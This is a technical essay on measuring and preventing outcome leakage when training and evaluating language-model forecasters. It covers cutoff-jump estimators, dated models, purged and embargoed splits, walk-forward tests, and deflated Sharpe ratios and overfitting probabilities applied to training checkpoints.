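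Both estimators assume that recent knowledge alone shouldn't cause a sudden jump in scores. In the clean copy, the jump in April 2026 was 0.012. In the copy exposed to the outcomes, it was 0.052, and a false cutoff placed 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. The method therefore detected the leak at the right date. But the true average score inflation, measured question by question against the clean copy, was 0.024, less than half the jump.

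Part of the difference came from an accidental bias toward no, which resembles the hidden-coin model. About 83% of the planted outcomes were no, and the copy that read them shifted toward no on all questions. Its average forecast was nearly 10 percentage points lower than the clean copy's, even on later questions that had no documents. The bias barely affected the Brier score on questions from before April 2026, about 18% of which resolved yes. On later questions, 35.5% of which resolved yes, it worsened the score by 0.028.

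This is unusually direct evidence that a model can learn a base rate from one period's outcomes and then do worse on the next. However, the model learned from documents that stated the outcomes, rather than from rewards. The two groups of questions may also have had different base rates because of how the researchers and the forecasting sites selected them, rather than because of a shock.

### What the estimators find in leading models

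Zhang and Stadie tested five models whose training data may extend beyond mid-2025 and used GPT-5, which has a stated cutoff of September 2024, as the clean comparison. They compared each model's performance on questions that resolved before and after July 2025. In the table, a positive number means the model did better on the earlier questions.

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Smallest effect the test would usually find |
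|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive, but the estimates depend on the comparison model. Qwen's rises to 0.055 when the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo replaces GPT-5. The test would also miss leakage that was equally strong before and after July 2025, which is possible because the models' training data probably continued past that date. The smallest effect the test would usually detect is almost twice the training gain of 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues reported, so a model could pass even if memory had produced an improvement of that size.

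A search for jumps at the stated cutoffs of four models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, also found no significant ones. The two comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have known many of the same outcomes, which would hide leakage in the others.

Zhang and Stadie had a better comparison for GPT-5.5. *ForecastBench* keeps the forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 submitted before the events happened, so those forecasts cannot contain the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the questions before the cutoff, because there were only 60 of them, compared with 339 after it.

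The jump is probably real. Dates without a cutoff also produced jumps, some significant, but none was larger than 0.048. Moving the assumed cutoff a month or two later shrank the jump about as much as we would expect if the real change came in December 2025. Moving it two months earlier gave a result that didn't fit, but only 18 questions remained before that date. The size of the jump is a less reliable guide to the average inflation, since the planted-leak experiment showed that a jump can be twice as large.

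The method also works on programming problems, where leaks were already known. After adjustment for changing difficulty, the solve rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 9 percentage points higher on problems published before their cutoffs than on those published after. The effect was more robust for GPT-4o than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the researchers separated easy problems from hard ones.

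### Models that cannot know the future

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are too weak to replace modern forecasters, but they can help measure leakage. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. The models scored similarly on general language tests.

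The researchers then asked the models whether 61,290 news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price and compared the answers with the next day's return. In the clean version, each year's headlines went to the previous year's model. In the other, the 2024 model rated all the headlines, so its training data covered most of the outcomes. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, for a portfolio that buys shares with good news and bets against those with bad news. Yan and colleagues ran the same test on another family of dated models, from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026), and the table includes those results.

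| Models | Without later knowledge | With later knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues' models, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues' models, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |

In the first two rows, later knowledge raised the ratio by 14% and 4%. Kelly and colleagues similarly report that portfolios from their dated models performed close to those from models trained on the full sample. The percentage increase is much larger in the third row, but those models did poorly in both versions.

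Yan and colleagues found that the clean model's signal was associated with 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) of return. Using the 2024 model for all years raised that figure only to 33.0. They also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, but this does not mean that leakage nearly doubled the result.

The premium comes from a regression on the clean model's rating and the difference between the two models' ratings. It measures how strongly returns follow the 2024 model's rating when the two disagree. It could be positive without any leakage, because two imperfect ratings of the same headline can each contain information the other lacks. Comparing 28.3 with 33.0 is therefore a better way to measure how much the backtest improves.

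*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes a different comparison, between a model trained only on text from before a certain date and an ordinary model of similar size. But limiting the training text also makes a model weaker, so part of any difference in their results would come from differences in ability rather than leakage. Yan and colleagues compare models from the same family, which removes more of the difference in ability.

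A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still reflect later events if someone used later information to choose that text. For example, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* warns about training only on news about companies that survived. Yan and colleagues used one recent model to select documents for instruction training and another to turn them into questions and answers. They allowed the second model to use only words from the original document and a fixed list of common function words. This restriction keeps out new facts, but it doesn't remove any hindsight from the selection of documents.

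### Why other tests give different answers

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) found much larger effects. It had models trade five large technology shares over two six-month periods, in 2021 and late 2024. Holding the shares earned about 25% in each period. Relative to that return, three ordinary models did 15 to 22 percentage points worse in the second period than in the first, while three commercial models with a cutoff of January 2020 did slightly better.

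This also compares scores before and after a cutoff, so it can't separate leakage from other changes. A strategy that traded at random also did about 10 points worse in the second period, even though it couldn't benefit from leakage. The stability of the dated models is better evidence, but with only five shares and two periods, a few lucky trades could heavily influence the results.

Sarkar and Vafa use a more convincing test in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asking a model about events that nobody could have predicted. When they gave Llama 2 70B transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked about risks for 2020, it mentioned "COVID-19", a term that didn't exist at the time of the calls, in 6.8% of its answers. A model also named the winner in 70 to 80% of US House elections decided by margins of 0.5 to 2%, where a forecaster should do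 little better than chance.

If a forecaster can name the winner 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence, its Brier score is 0.188 instead of 0.25, an inflation of about 0.06. This is similar to the result of the planted-leak experiment with 64 copies. But close elections are an extreme case, because they leave little room for honest skill and the press reports the winners widely. A model that passes Sarkar and Vafa's test could still have leakage on ordinary questions.

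Next-day share returns are at the other extreme, because few articles connect a particular headline with the next day's price change and a model has little chance to learn the answer. This may explain why dated models lose so little in the trading tests. Outcomes of forecasting questions are usually easier to find in text, because someone must be able to look them up to resolve the question. The small losses on share prices are therefore only weak evidence that leakage adds little to scores on Polymarket questions.

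### Measuring leakage in a trained forecaster

Zhang and Stadie's estimators assume a model with no search tools and no training after its cutoff. Neither estimator can measure leaks from search results, because the results can include information from after the cutoff. Training on resolved questions also exposes the model to outcomes, up to the last question in the training set.

A researcher could test for this by treating that date as the cutoff and comparing the trained model with the version from before training. Both would forecast questions from before and after the date that neither had trained on. Anything both remembered from pretraining would largely cancel out. If the trained model's advantage dropped suddenly at the date, the model probably learned something specific to the training period. No published forecasting run seems to include this test.

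The drop would reflect both memorised facts and learned base rates, as it did in the planted-leak experiment. A common shock that lasted for months after the date would affect questions on both sides of it and might produce no drop. The test would also need many questions close to the date, spread over different events, to detect an effect as small as the gains that training has produced so far.

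## Can purged and embargoed splits keep training and test data apart?

Financial researchers had to separate training data from test data long before anyone trained language models to forecast. They train a trading model on past decisions whose results took days or weeks to arrive, and test it on other decisions from the same history. Marcos López de Prado, a specialist in machine learning for investment, proposed rules that use dates to separate the two sets of decisions. Forecasting questions also have start and end dates, so researchers can apply the rules to them directly. But he designed the rules for numbers such as prices, whereas the text of a question written in August can mention what happened in April.

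### Why shuffling gives answers away

Cross-validation is a common way to test a model when data are scarce. The researcher shuffles the examples and divides them into, say, five parts, then trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been the test set once. The method assumes that the examples are independent. López de Prado (2018) warns in *Cross-Validation in Finance*, a chapter of *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, that models trained on financial data will overfit and that cross-validation won't detect it. Using cross-validation to choose a model's settings makes the overfitting worse.

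Much of the leakage between training and test data comes from outcomes that overlap in time. Suppose a researcher asks every trading day whether a share will close higher 30 trading days later. Questions from consecutive days share 29 of their 30 daily price changes. If those changes are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the two questions have the same answer about 92% of the time. If the questions are shuffled into five equal parts and one part is used for testing, about 96% of test questions have a question from the day before or after in the training data. A model could copy that question's answer and be right about 92% of the time, but it would do no better than chance on new data.

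López de Prado (2017) explains in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* that if the information X available to the model changes slowly and the outcomes Y overlap, then Xₜ ≈ Xₜ₊₁ and Yₜ ≈ Yₜ₊₁. A model trained on day t can then repeat its answer on day t + 1 and be right, even if X has nothing to do with the outcome. He also proposes giving overlapping examples less weight in training, but this doesn't separate training data from test data.

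### The rules for purging and the embargo

Purging removes training examples that overlap in time with test examples. Let a test example run from a to b and a training example from s to e. For a forecasting question, the span runs from the as-of date to the resolution. The researcher removes the training example if it meets any of these conditions:

- It starts during the test example's span (a ≤ s ≤ b).
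- It ends during that span (a ≤ e ≤ b).
- It covers the whole span (s ≤ a and b ≤ e).

Together, the conditions amount to s ≤ b and e ≥ a.

The embargo removes training examples that start shortly after the test. Financial models often use inputs computed from past data, such as the average price over the past 30 days, which on 3 July consists mostly of prices from June. To apply an embargo of length h, the researcher extends the end of each test example from b to b + h and then purges as before. López de Prado writes that an h of about 1% of the time steps in the dataset is often enough to prevent all leakage. He sees no need for a gap before the test, because a forecaster could already have known any outcome settled by the time the test begins.

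Take a dataset that covers 2024 and 2025, with a test block from 1 April to 30 June 2025. One per cent of two years is about seven days, so the embargo lasts until 7 July. If there are enough test questions for their spans to cover every day of the block, the researcher can treat it as a single span. These are four possible training questions:

| Subject of the training question | As-of date | Resolution | Decision |
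|---|---|---|---|
| An interest-rate decision in January | 6 January | 29 January | Keep, because the outcome was known before April |
| Whether a bill will pass by 20 April | 10 February | 20 April | Purge, because it resolves during the test block |
| A local election in late July | 3 July | 24 July | Remove under the embargo |
| Whether tariffs announced in April will still apply on 30 September | 12 August | 30 September | Keep, because it starts after the embargo |

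Purging by the date each question actually resolved can bias the training data. Suppose 100 questions from February ask whether various events will happen before the end of June, and 20 of the events happen in March. Those 20 questions resolve yes before the test block begins in April, so they stay in the training set. The other 80 are still open in April, so purging removes them. Of the original 100 questions, the model then trains only on ones that resolved yes. Purging by scheduled closing date would remove all 100.

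The scheduled date isn't always safe either, because a market may stop trading several days before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher can avoid both problems by ending each span at the later of the two dates.

Purging also removes long questions more often than short ones. If the test block starts in April, a one-week question overlaps with it only if its as-of date falls in the last week of March, while a six-month question overlaps if its as-of date is in October or later. In a seven-month training window, such as those in *AlphaBet* and *Future-as-Label*, few six-month questions would remain, so the model would train mainly on short-range questions.

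### Testing on every combination of blocks

Once purging has removed the overlaps, a researcher can train on data from both before and after a test block. Combinatorial purged cross-validation uses this to test a model on many combinations of blocks. The researcher divides the history into N consecutive groups without shuffling and tests on every possible choice of k groups. Each time, the model trains on the remaining groups, after purging and an embargo. The number of train-test splits is

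C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!),

and each group is in the test set in a fraction k/N of them. The researcher can therefore assemble

φ = (k/N) × C(N, k)

complete backtests, or paths, each with one set of forecasts for every group.

Six groups with two in each test give 15 splits and five paths. The first path takes its forecasts for groups 1 and 2 from the split that tests those two together, its forecasts for group 3 from the split that tests groups 1 and 3, and so on up to group 6. Ten groups with five in each test would give 252 splits and 126 paths. López de Prado aims to get a distribution of results instead of one number that may depend heavily on luck.

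But all the paths cover the same history. A forecaster that gives every question 50%, whatever its training data, would get the same score on all five paths. The spread between paths therefore shows how much the results depend on the choice of training data, but not how much they depend on which events happened to occur. In the hidden-coin model, six periods contain six coin flips, and recombining them into 126 or a thousand paths adds no new flips.

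The method also takes a lot of computing time for language models, because each split needs its own training run. Turtel and colleagues report using eight H100 processors (high-end AI chips) for about three days. If that is the time for one run, fifteen splits would take more than six weeks on the same hardware.

### Later text contains earlier outcomes

In the worked example, the date rules keep the August question about tariffs in the training set because its as-of date is six weeks after the test block and its outcome isn't known until the end of September. But its wording makes clear that tariffs were announced in April. If the test set contains a question with an as-of date of 1 April on whether the US would announce new tariffs that month, a model trained on the August question may know the answer.

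The news attached to questions can contain many more such facts. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training a forecaster, includes an example prompt about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid. The prompt uses information up to 8 July 2025, one day after the embargo in the worked example ends, so with a test block from April to June, the rules would keep it in the training data. But its news summaries mention that Paris Saint-Germain had won the Champions League, whose final was on 31 May, and this answers any test question about who would win that competition. The recipe avoids this problem by testing only on events that come after the training data.

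A longer embargo would not solve this. June's prices stop affecting a 30-day average by August, but articles may mention the April tariffs for years. Elections, wars and market crashes will stay in the news long after some other outcomes have dropped out of it, so the facts most likely to get through an embargo are about common shocks.

How much a model learns from facts in its prompts is uncertain. GRPO changes the probability of the text the model writes, not of the prompt, so the August prompt can affect the parameters only through the rollouts. This could happen if the model reasons that the tariffs have applied since April and earns an above-average reward. In Zhang and Stadie's planted-leak experiment, even one exposure to an outcome had a measurable effect, but their model was learning to reproduce the documents themselves. Nobody seems to have measured the effect when outcomes appear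 only in the prompts of a reinforcement learning run.

Combinatorial tests often train on data from after the test period. With six groups and two in each test, only one of the 15 splits places all the training data before both test groups. Across all the splits, the model has trained on at least one later group in 24 of the 30 times it forecasts a test group. Purging and an embargo would remove the overlaps at the edges but leave the later articles in the training data, so training on later blocks and testing on earlier ones is still unsafe for questions with text.

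López de Prado disputes the claim, made by supporters of chronological tests, that training on later data makes a model look too good when it forecasts the past. If it did, he argues, tests run backwards through history would systematically show better results than tests run forwards, and he says they don't. This may be true of trading strategies that use prices. With news articles, the backward tests probably would look better, since the model would have read about many of the outcomes.

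### Walk-forward tests

A walk-forward test avoids this leak by training only on the past. *Backtesting through Cross-Validation* (López de Prado, 2018) defines the test as a simulation of how a strategy would have performed, with each decision based on earlier observations. For example, a researcher might train a model on questions from August to December and test it on those from January to March, then add those three months to the training data and test on April to June.

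Purging is still necessary. Training on a question with an as-of date in December and a resolution in February would leak information about events in the first test period, so the question must be held back until the second round of training. No embargo is needed because no training data come after the test period. Guo and colleagues similarly tested their models on three successive periods of share prices, but they didn't retrain them between periods.

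López de Prado accepts that a walk-forward test shows what a forecaster could have done at the time and, with proper purging, has no leakage. He objects that it tests only one sequence of events and that its early forecasts are based on little data. The textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* also names the single historical path as the method's main drawback.

The order of events also matters. López de Prado describes a strategy for US shares that starts in January 2007. It learns to stay neutral from the rises and falls up to March 2009, then learns to buy from the long rally that follows. If the same years had come in the opposite order, it would have learned to buy just before the crash. A good result may therefore depend on an order of events that won't repeat.

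Forecasting questions make the shortage of periods worse because the usable history starts at the model's knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues' sixteen months of questions would allow four months of initial training and four three-month tests. In the hidden-coin model, the coin alone would give the average score of a forecaster that always answers 2/3 a standard error of 0.028 over four independent periods. That is larger than the gain from training in Turtel and colleagues' best version. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 31 periods, or nearly eight years of quarterly tests.

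Researchers can also spoil a walk-forward test by trying many designs until one succeeds. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, finds that searching over many versions of a model produces statistically significant backtests even when nothing is predictable. He proposes running the entire procedure on artificial data with nothing to predict and rejecting it if it still produces significant walk-forward results.

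A similar check could reveal some faults in a split of forecasting questions. The researcher would replace the real outcomes with coin flips, giving duplicate questions the same flip, and train the model on the flips. If the model then did better than chance on the test questions, duplicates had probably ended up in both the training and test sets. The check would miss the tariff question, because the text contains the real outcome, which is unrelated to the flips.

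### Pretraining and lasting shocks

A trading model is usually trained from scratch, so a researcher who purges its training examples controls everything it learns. But purging can't remove what a language model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data cover the test period, even a perfect walk-forward split may test the model on events it has already learned about.

The Tinker recipe addresses this by advising users to choose a model whose pretraining ended before the questions began. For its default model, Qwen3.8-27B, it gives a cutoff of early 2025 but notes that this date comes from the model's own answers and that the publisher hasn't confirmed it. Pęzik and colleagues' tests showed that such answers are poor evidence. If Qwen3.8's real cutoff is in 2026, moving the split date within 2025 would not help.

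A shock can also last from the training period into the test period. Suppose the hidden coin has a 90% chance of keeping its side from one period to the next, and a model has learned to forecast 2/3 during a heads period. The table shows how the model would do on later questions if the researcher left some periods empty between training and testing.

| Periods left empty | Chance that the coin still shows heads | Expected Brier score |
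|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.233 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.242 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.255 |
| 9 | 55% | 0.272 |

The untrained forecast of 50% always scores 0.250. With no gap between the training and test data, the trained model appears to have improved. Its expected score becomes worse than 0.250 only once the researcher leaves three periods empty. If a period lasts three months, that gap is nine months, which is longer than some training windows. A gap of a few days, like the embargo in the worked example, would make almost no difference.

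The right gap between training and test data depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to use the model next month should test it with little or no gap, because a habit that suits current conditions will probably still be useful then. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned general judgement needs test questions from different conditions. A long gap makes a change of conditions more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

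### How three training runs split their questions

The Tinker recipe has the most detailed rules of the three. It uses 1,200 dated snapshots of prediction markets from the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, covering 869 events. An event usually has two markets but occasionally more than 100, and each market becomes a yes-or-no question. The split date is 20 October 2025:

| Group of events | Number of events | Questions |
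|---|---|---|
| All markets closed before the split date | 613 | 3,587 for training |
| First observed on or after the split date | 207 | 1,180 for validation |
| Open across the split date | 49 | Excluded |

By default, the recipe then reduces the two sets to 1,024 training questions and 256 validation questions. Both models trained with the recipe improved on the validation set.

Excluding the 49 events is a form of purging. The recipe also keeps all markets from one event on the same side of the split. Without this rule, the model might train on the market for a Paris Saint-Germain win, which resolved yes, and then be tested on the market for a Real Madrid win in the same match. The recipe uses only the earliest snapshot of each market, so the same question can't appear several times with different news.

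Separate events can still have a common cause. The US government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025, a period that included the split date. Questions about votes in Congress or the release of economic statistics could therefore depend on the shutdown in both the training and test data, even if each event's markets were kept together.

The recipe sorts events by when their markets closed, but Thinking Machines doesn't specify whether this means the scheduled or the actual time. The example market's closing time is recorded to a fraction of a second, which looks more like the moment trading stopped than a time set in advance. If so, markets that closed early because something happened could enter the training set while similar markets that stayed open were dropped. The prompt also includes the closing time, so when a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline,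 an early closing time could reveal that it did.

Turtel and colleagues placed the as-of date of every test question after the latest resolution of any training question, so no training span overlaps with a test span and no training question comes from after the test. This is the safest arrangement of dates, although it provides only one test period. Their other checks on the test set don't compare the subjects of test questions with those of training questions. Similar subjects are not a leak, because a forecaster at the time could have known the earlier outcomes, but they make it easier for habits learned from one period to succeed in the next.

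Mantic split its training and test data less cautiously. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. It then tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, in the middle of the training period. If the training questions are spread evenly, about 18% come from the test quarter and another 35% from the six months after it.

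Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best commercial models in the comparison. On this logarithmic scale, 0 corresponds to always forecasting 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. The overall rate of yes answers seems to explain little of the improvement. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the rate in the previous tournament, scored 22.3, and using the correct rate for the test quarter would have added less than one point.

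Mantic describes the test questions as unseen, which presumably means that none of them was in the training set. The training set could still include other questions about the same events. Mantic's post mentions no purging, embargo or removal of related questions, although Mantic may have taken such steps without reporting them. None of the three accounts mentions removing training questions for sharing a subject with a test question. This matters most for Mantic because some of its training questions come from during and after the test period.

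If training had revealed the answers to 12% of the test questions, that alone would have raised the average score by about the same seven points. There is no direct evidence of such a leak, and the other results are compatible with either explanation. Before training, Mantic's research system collected information on each question and put a summary into the prompt. A version of the model without this research or Mantic's forecasting tools gained only three points. Mantic suggests that research and tools make training more effective, but research on questions from late 2025 could also have given the model more facts about the spring.

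The trained model's forecasts also differed from those of the leading commercial models, and two of the five forecasts in the best combination came from it. Mantic sees this as a sign that the model learned a different but equally accurate way to forecast. Leaked facts could have the same effect, because the comparison models would lack them. Mantic chose models whose knowledge cutoffs came before the tournament and did not train them on later questions.

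Mantic chose the second quarter because it considered the autumn tournament's questions lower in quality, with smaller differences between strong and weak forecasters. That is a reasonable concern, but Mantic could have kept the same test and trained only on questions that resolved before April 2025, which would leave roughly half the training period. To separate the effect of leakage from the effect of having less data, Mantic could train a second copy of the model on a random sample of the same size from the full seventeen months and compare the two on the same tournament.

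## Can a score be corrected for luck and for the number of models tried?

A researcher who has kept training and test questions apart still has to choose a model. Training produces many candidates, including versions with different settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The researcher usually keeps the one with the best score, which may be the most skilful or only the luckiest. Financial researchers have the same problem when choosing among trading strategies, and have developed formulas to allow for luck.

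### Who wins the hidden-coin contest

Paleka and colleagues use the hidden coin to show how a contest can reward lucky bets. Three forecasters answer the same long list of questions. One bets on heads by giving every question a probability of 2/3, another bets on tails by giving 1/3, and an honest one gives 1/2. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better. The table shows each forecaster's expected score per question.

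| Forecast on every question | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but in any single contest a forecaster who bet on the side the coin landed on has a better expected score, −0.64, and wins. Someone who then relies on that winner in the next period should expect a score of −0.75, compared with −0.69 for the honest forecaster. Adding questions to the contest makes it more certain that a forecaster who bet on the coin will beat the honest one.

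Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest who placed such bets on purpose, choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each forecast. A language model can make such bets by accident. If a researcher tests many models that lean in different directions, the one whose lean matches what happened in the test period will probably come first, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues aren't sure that current models lean consistently enough for this to matter much. Training on a single period could make their lean more consistent by pushing many forecasts in the same direction.

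Choosing a checkpoint works the same way. If a model's forecasts drift up and down during training, selecting by validation score favours the checkpoint whose forecasts happened to have drifted in the direction that matched outcomes in the validation months.

### The best of many trials

Financial researchers often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its profit with how much its returns vary:

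SR = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

The risk-free return is what safe government debt would have earned. A strategy that beats it by 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05, or about 0.8 annualized.

Suppose a researcher tries N strategies that have no skill at all. Their true Sharpe ratios are zero, but luck spreads the measured ones around zero with a standard deviation of s. On average, the best of them reaches about

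SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where z(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets is about 1.6 for ten independent trials, 2.5 for 100 and 3.3 for 1,000.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in a paper of that name, uses SR₀ as the bar that the chosen strategy has to clear:

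DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

Here T is the number of returns, and Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. The skewness g₃ is negative when a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses. The kurtosis g₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis can both make a good record less convincing, because the large losses may not have happened yet. A DSR of 0.5 means the strategy did only as well as the best of N unskilled ones would on average. Researchers commonly require at least 0.95.

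*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) describes a search over 901 rules for trading the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola against each other. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28, and adjusting for skewness and kurtosis barely changed it. But its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was only 0.423, so the search would probably have found a rule that scored at least as well even if all 901 had a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

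The trials in such a search are rarely independent, since many rules differ only slightly. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses the effective number of trials in the formula instead of the total. In *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019), the researchers used a clustering method to sort 2,304 strategies into nine groups and treated each group as one trial. This put the bar at a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.11. The chosen strategy reached 0.09 and had a DSR of 0.40. With 2,304 independent trials and the same spread between them, the bar would have been about 0.25 and the DSR about 0.02.

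A high score is more likely to be luck when the record is short. The annual Sharpe ratio of an unskilled strategy, measured over Y years, has a standard deviation of about 1/√Y. The best of 45 independent unskilled strategies will therefore reach a ratio of 1 on average with five years of data, and almost 3 with seven months. *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) advises against trying more than 45 variations on five years of daily data.

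### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another method tests the selection process itself. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask how often the strategy that does best on one part of the data falls below the median on the rest. They estimate this probability as follows:

1. Make a table of results with one row for each day and one column for each strategy tried.
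2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, in order of time. Sixteen is a reasonable number.
3. Choose half of the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing. With sixteen blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each choice, find the strategy that does best in the selection half and its rank in the test half, where rank 1 is the worst and rank N the best.
5. Calculate ω = rank / (N + 1) and λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). A negative λ means that the chosen strategy fell below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of negative values.

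Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 rules for trading on particular days of the month. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. In an ordinary test, which ignores the search, that was 2.83 standard errors above zero, even though the prices had no real pattern. About 250 independent trials are enough for the best one to reach that level by luck. The estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

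Choosing a strategy at random would give a probability of about 50%, which is a more useful comparison than 100%. Bailey and colleagues report an example that reaches nearly 100%, but they had adjusted each of its 100 strategies to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole record, so any gain in one half had to be lost in the other.

The method gives a high probability when all the strategies are equally good, even though any choice would then be fine. Its result also looks better than it should if the researcher leaves failed attempts out of the table. Bailey and colleagues count only the final result of an automated search as a trial. By this rule, a training run with 128 updates is one trial if the researcher always keeps the final model. If the researcher instead picks the best of eight checkpoints by validation score, there are eight candidates.

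It is easy to lose track of how many models were tried. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, by the same group, notes that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) logged every variant while testing language models on news about large US companies. They chose models and rules using data from two quarters of 2025, froze the plan, and then unlocked the results for January to July 2026 only once.

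Their own model's readings had a correlation with the day's share-price moves of 0.055 in one validation quarter and 0.065 in the other. In the sealed test, the correlation fell to 0.020, and no trading strategy in the plan held up after accounting for costs and the DSR. Every model with a clearly positive validation result did worse in the test. Some decline is normal after selecting good results, but a change in market conditions could also have lowered all the results at once. Success in two separate quarters was weak evidence about the next seven months.

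### From returns to Brier scores

To apply these methods to forecasting, a researcher can replace the return with the improvement in Brier score over a baseline forecast b:

D = (b − y)² − (p − y)².

A positive D means that the model's forecast p was closer to the outcome y than the baseline was. The baseline could be the untrained model's forecast, a constant 50% or the market price. The mean of D divided by the standard deviation of D then takes the place of the Sharpe ratio.

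The correction for skewness matters for rare events. Suppose the baseline gives 10%, the model gives 5%, and the model is right. The model gains 0.0075 on each of the 95% of questions that resolve no and loses 0.0925 on each of the 5% that resolve yes. Its average gain is 0.0025, and the ratio of that average to the standard deviation is 0.115. The skewness is −4.1 and the kurtosis is 18, so the standard error of the ratio is 24% larger than the usual formula would give. There is a 36% chance that none of twenty such questions resolves yes, in which case the model would beat the baseline on all of them.

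The choice of T matters much more. Treating every question as a separate return counts related questions as independent evidence. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* notes that the usual correction allows for skewness and kurtosis but not for correlation over time. It is better to average D over all the markets in an event and treat each event as one observation. This accounts for correlation between the markets on one football match, but not between events affected by the same fall in financial markets. If a shock lasts for months, the researcher would need to average D over the whole period and treat it as one observation.

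### Nine checkpoints in the Tinker recipe

The public recipe from Thinking Machines provides real numbers for such a calculation. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.75. The recipe evaluates the model on the validation questions before training and then every 16 steps. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B:

| Training step | Validation reward | Correct side of 50% |
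|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7998 | 72.92% |
| 16 | 0.8166 | 74.32% |
| 32 | 0.8207 | 73.88% |
| 48 | 0.8222 | 73.97% |
| 64 | 0.8262 | 74.54% |
| 80 | 0.8202 | 73.61% |
| 96 | 0.8071 | 72.22% |
| 112 | 0.8288 | 74.78% |
| 128 | 0.8294 | 75.34% |

Training raised the reward by 0.0296. Thinking Machines calls this a consistent improvement and suggests that the learned behaviour generalizes beyond the training events. But at step 96 the model had lost about three quarters of its gain, and it regained almost all of it by step 112.

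Thinking Machines gives no standard errors, and calculating one would require the scores for each event. For illustration, we assume that the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.15 across events, which is plausible given the results in an earlier version of Turtel and colleagues' paper. That version compares two of their trained models on about 3,300 questions, and the interval for the difference implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 per question.

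The validation set has 207 events. If they are independent, the standard error is 0.15/√207, or 0.0104, and the gain is 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. If the improvements on different events instead have an average correlation of 0.02, also an illustrative figure, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 206 × 0.02 = 5.12, the standard error becomes 0.0236, and the gain is about 1.25 standard errors.

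Picking the best checkpoint also inflates the score, so a researcher has to correct for it. The eight rewards after training began have a standard deviation of 0.0073, and the best of eight independent results is on average 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. The correction is therefore about 0.010, which leaves a gain of 0.019.

| | Independent events | Correlation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.010 | 0.024 |
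| Full gain of 0.0296, in standard errors | 2.8 | 1.25 |
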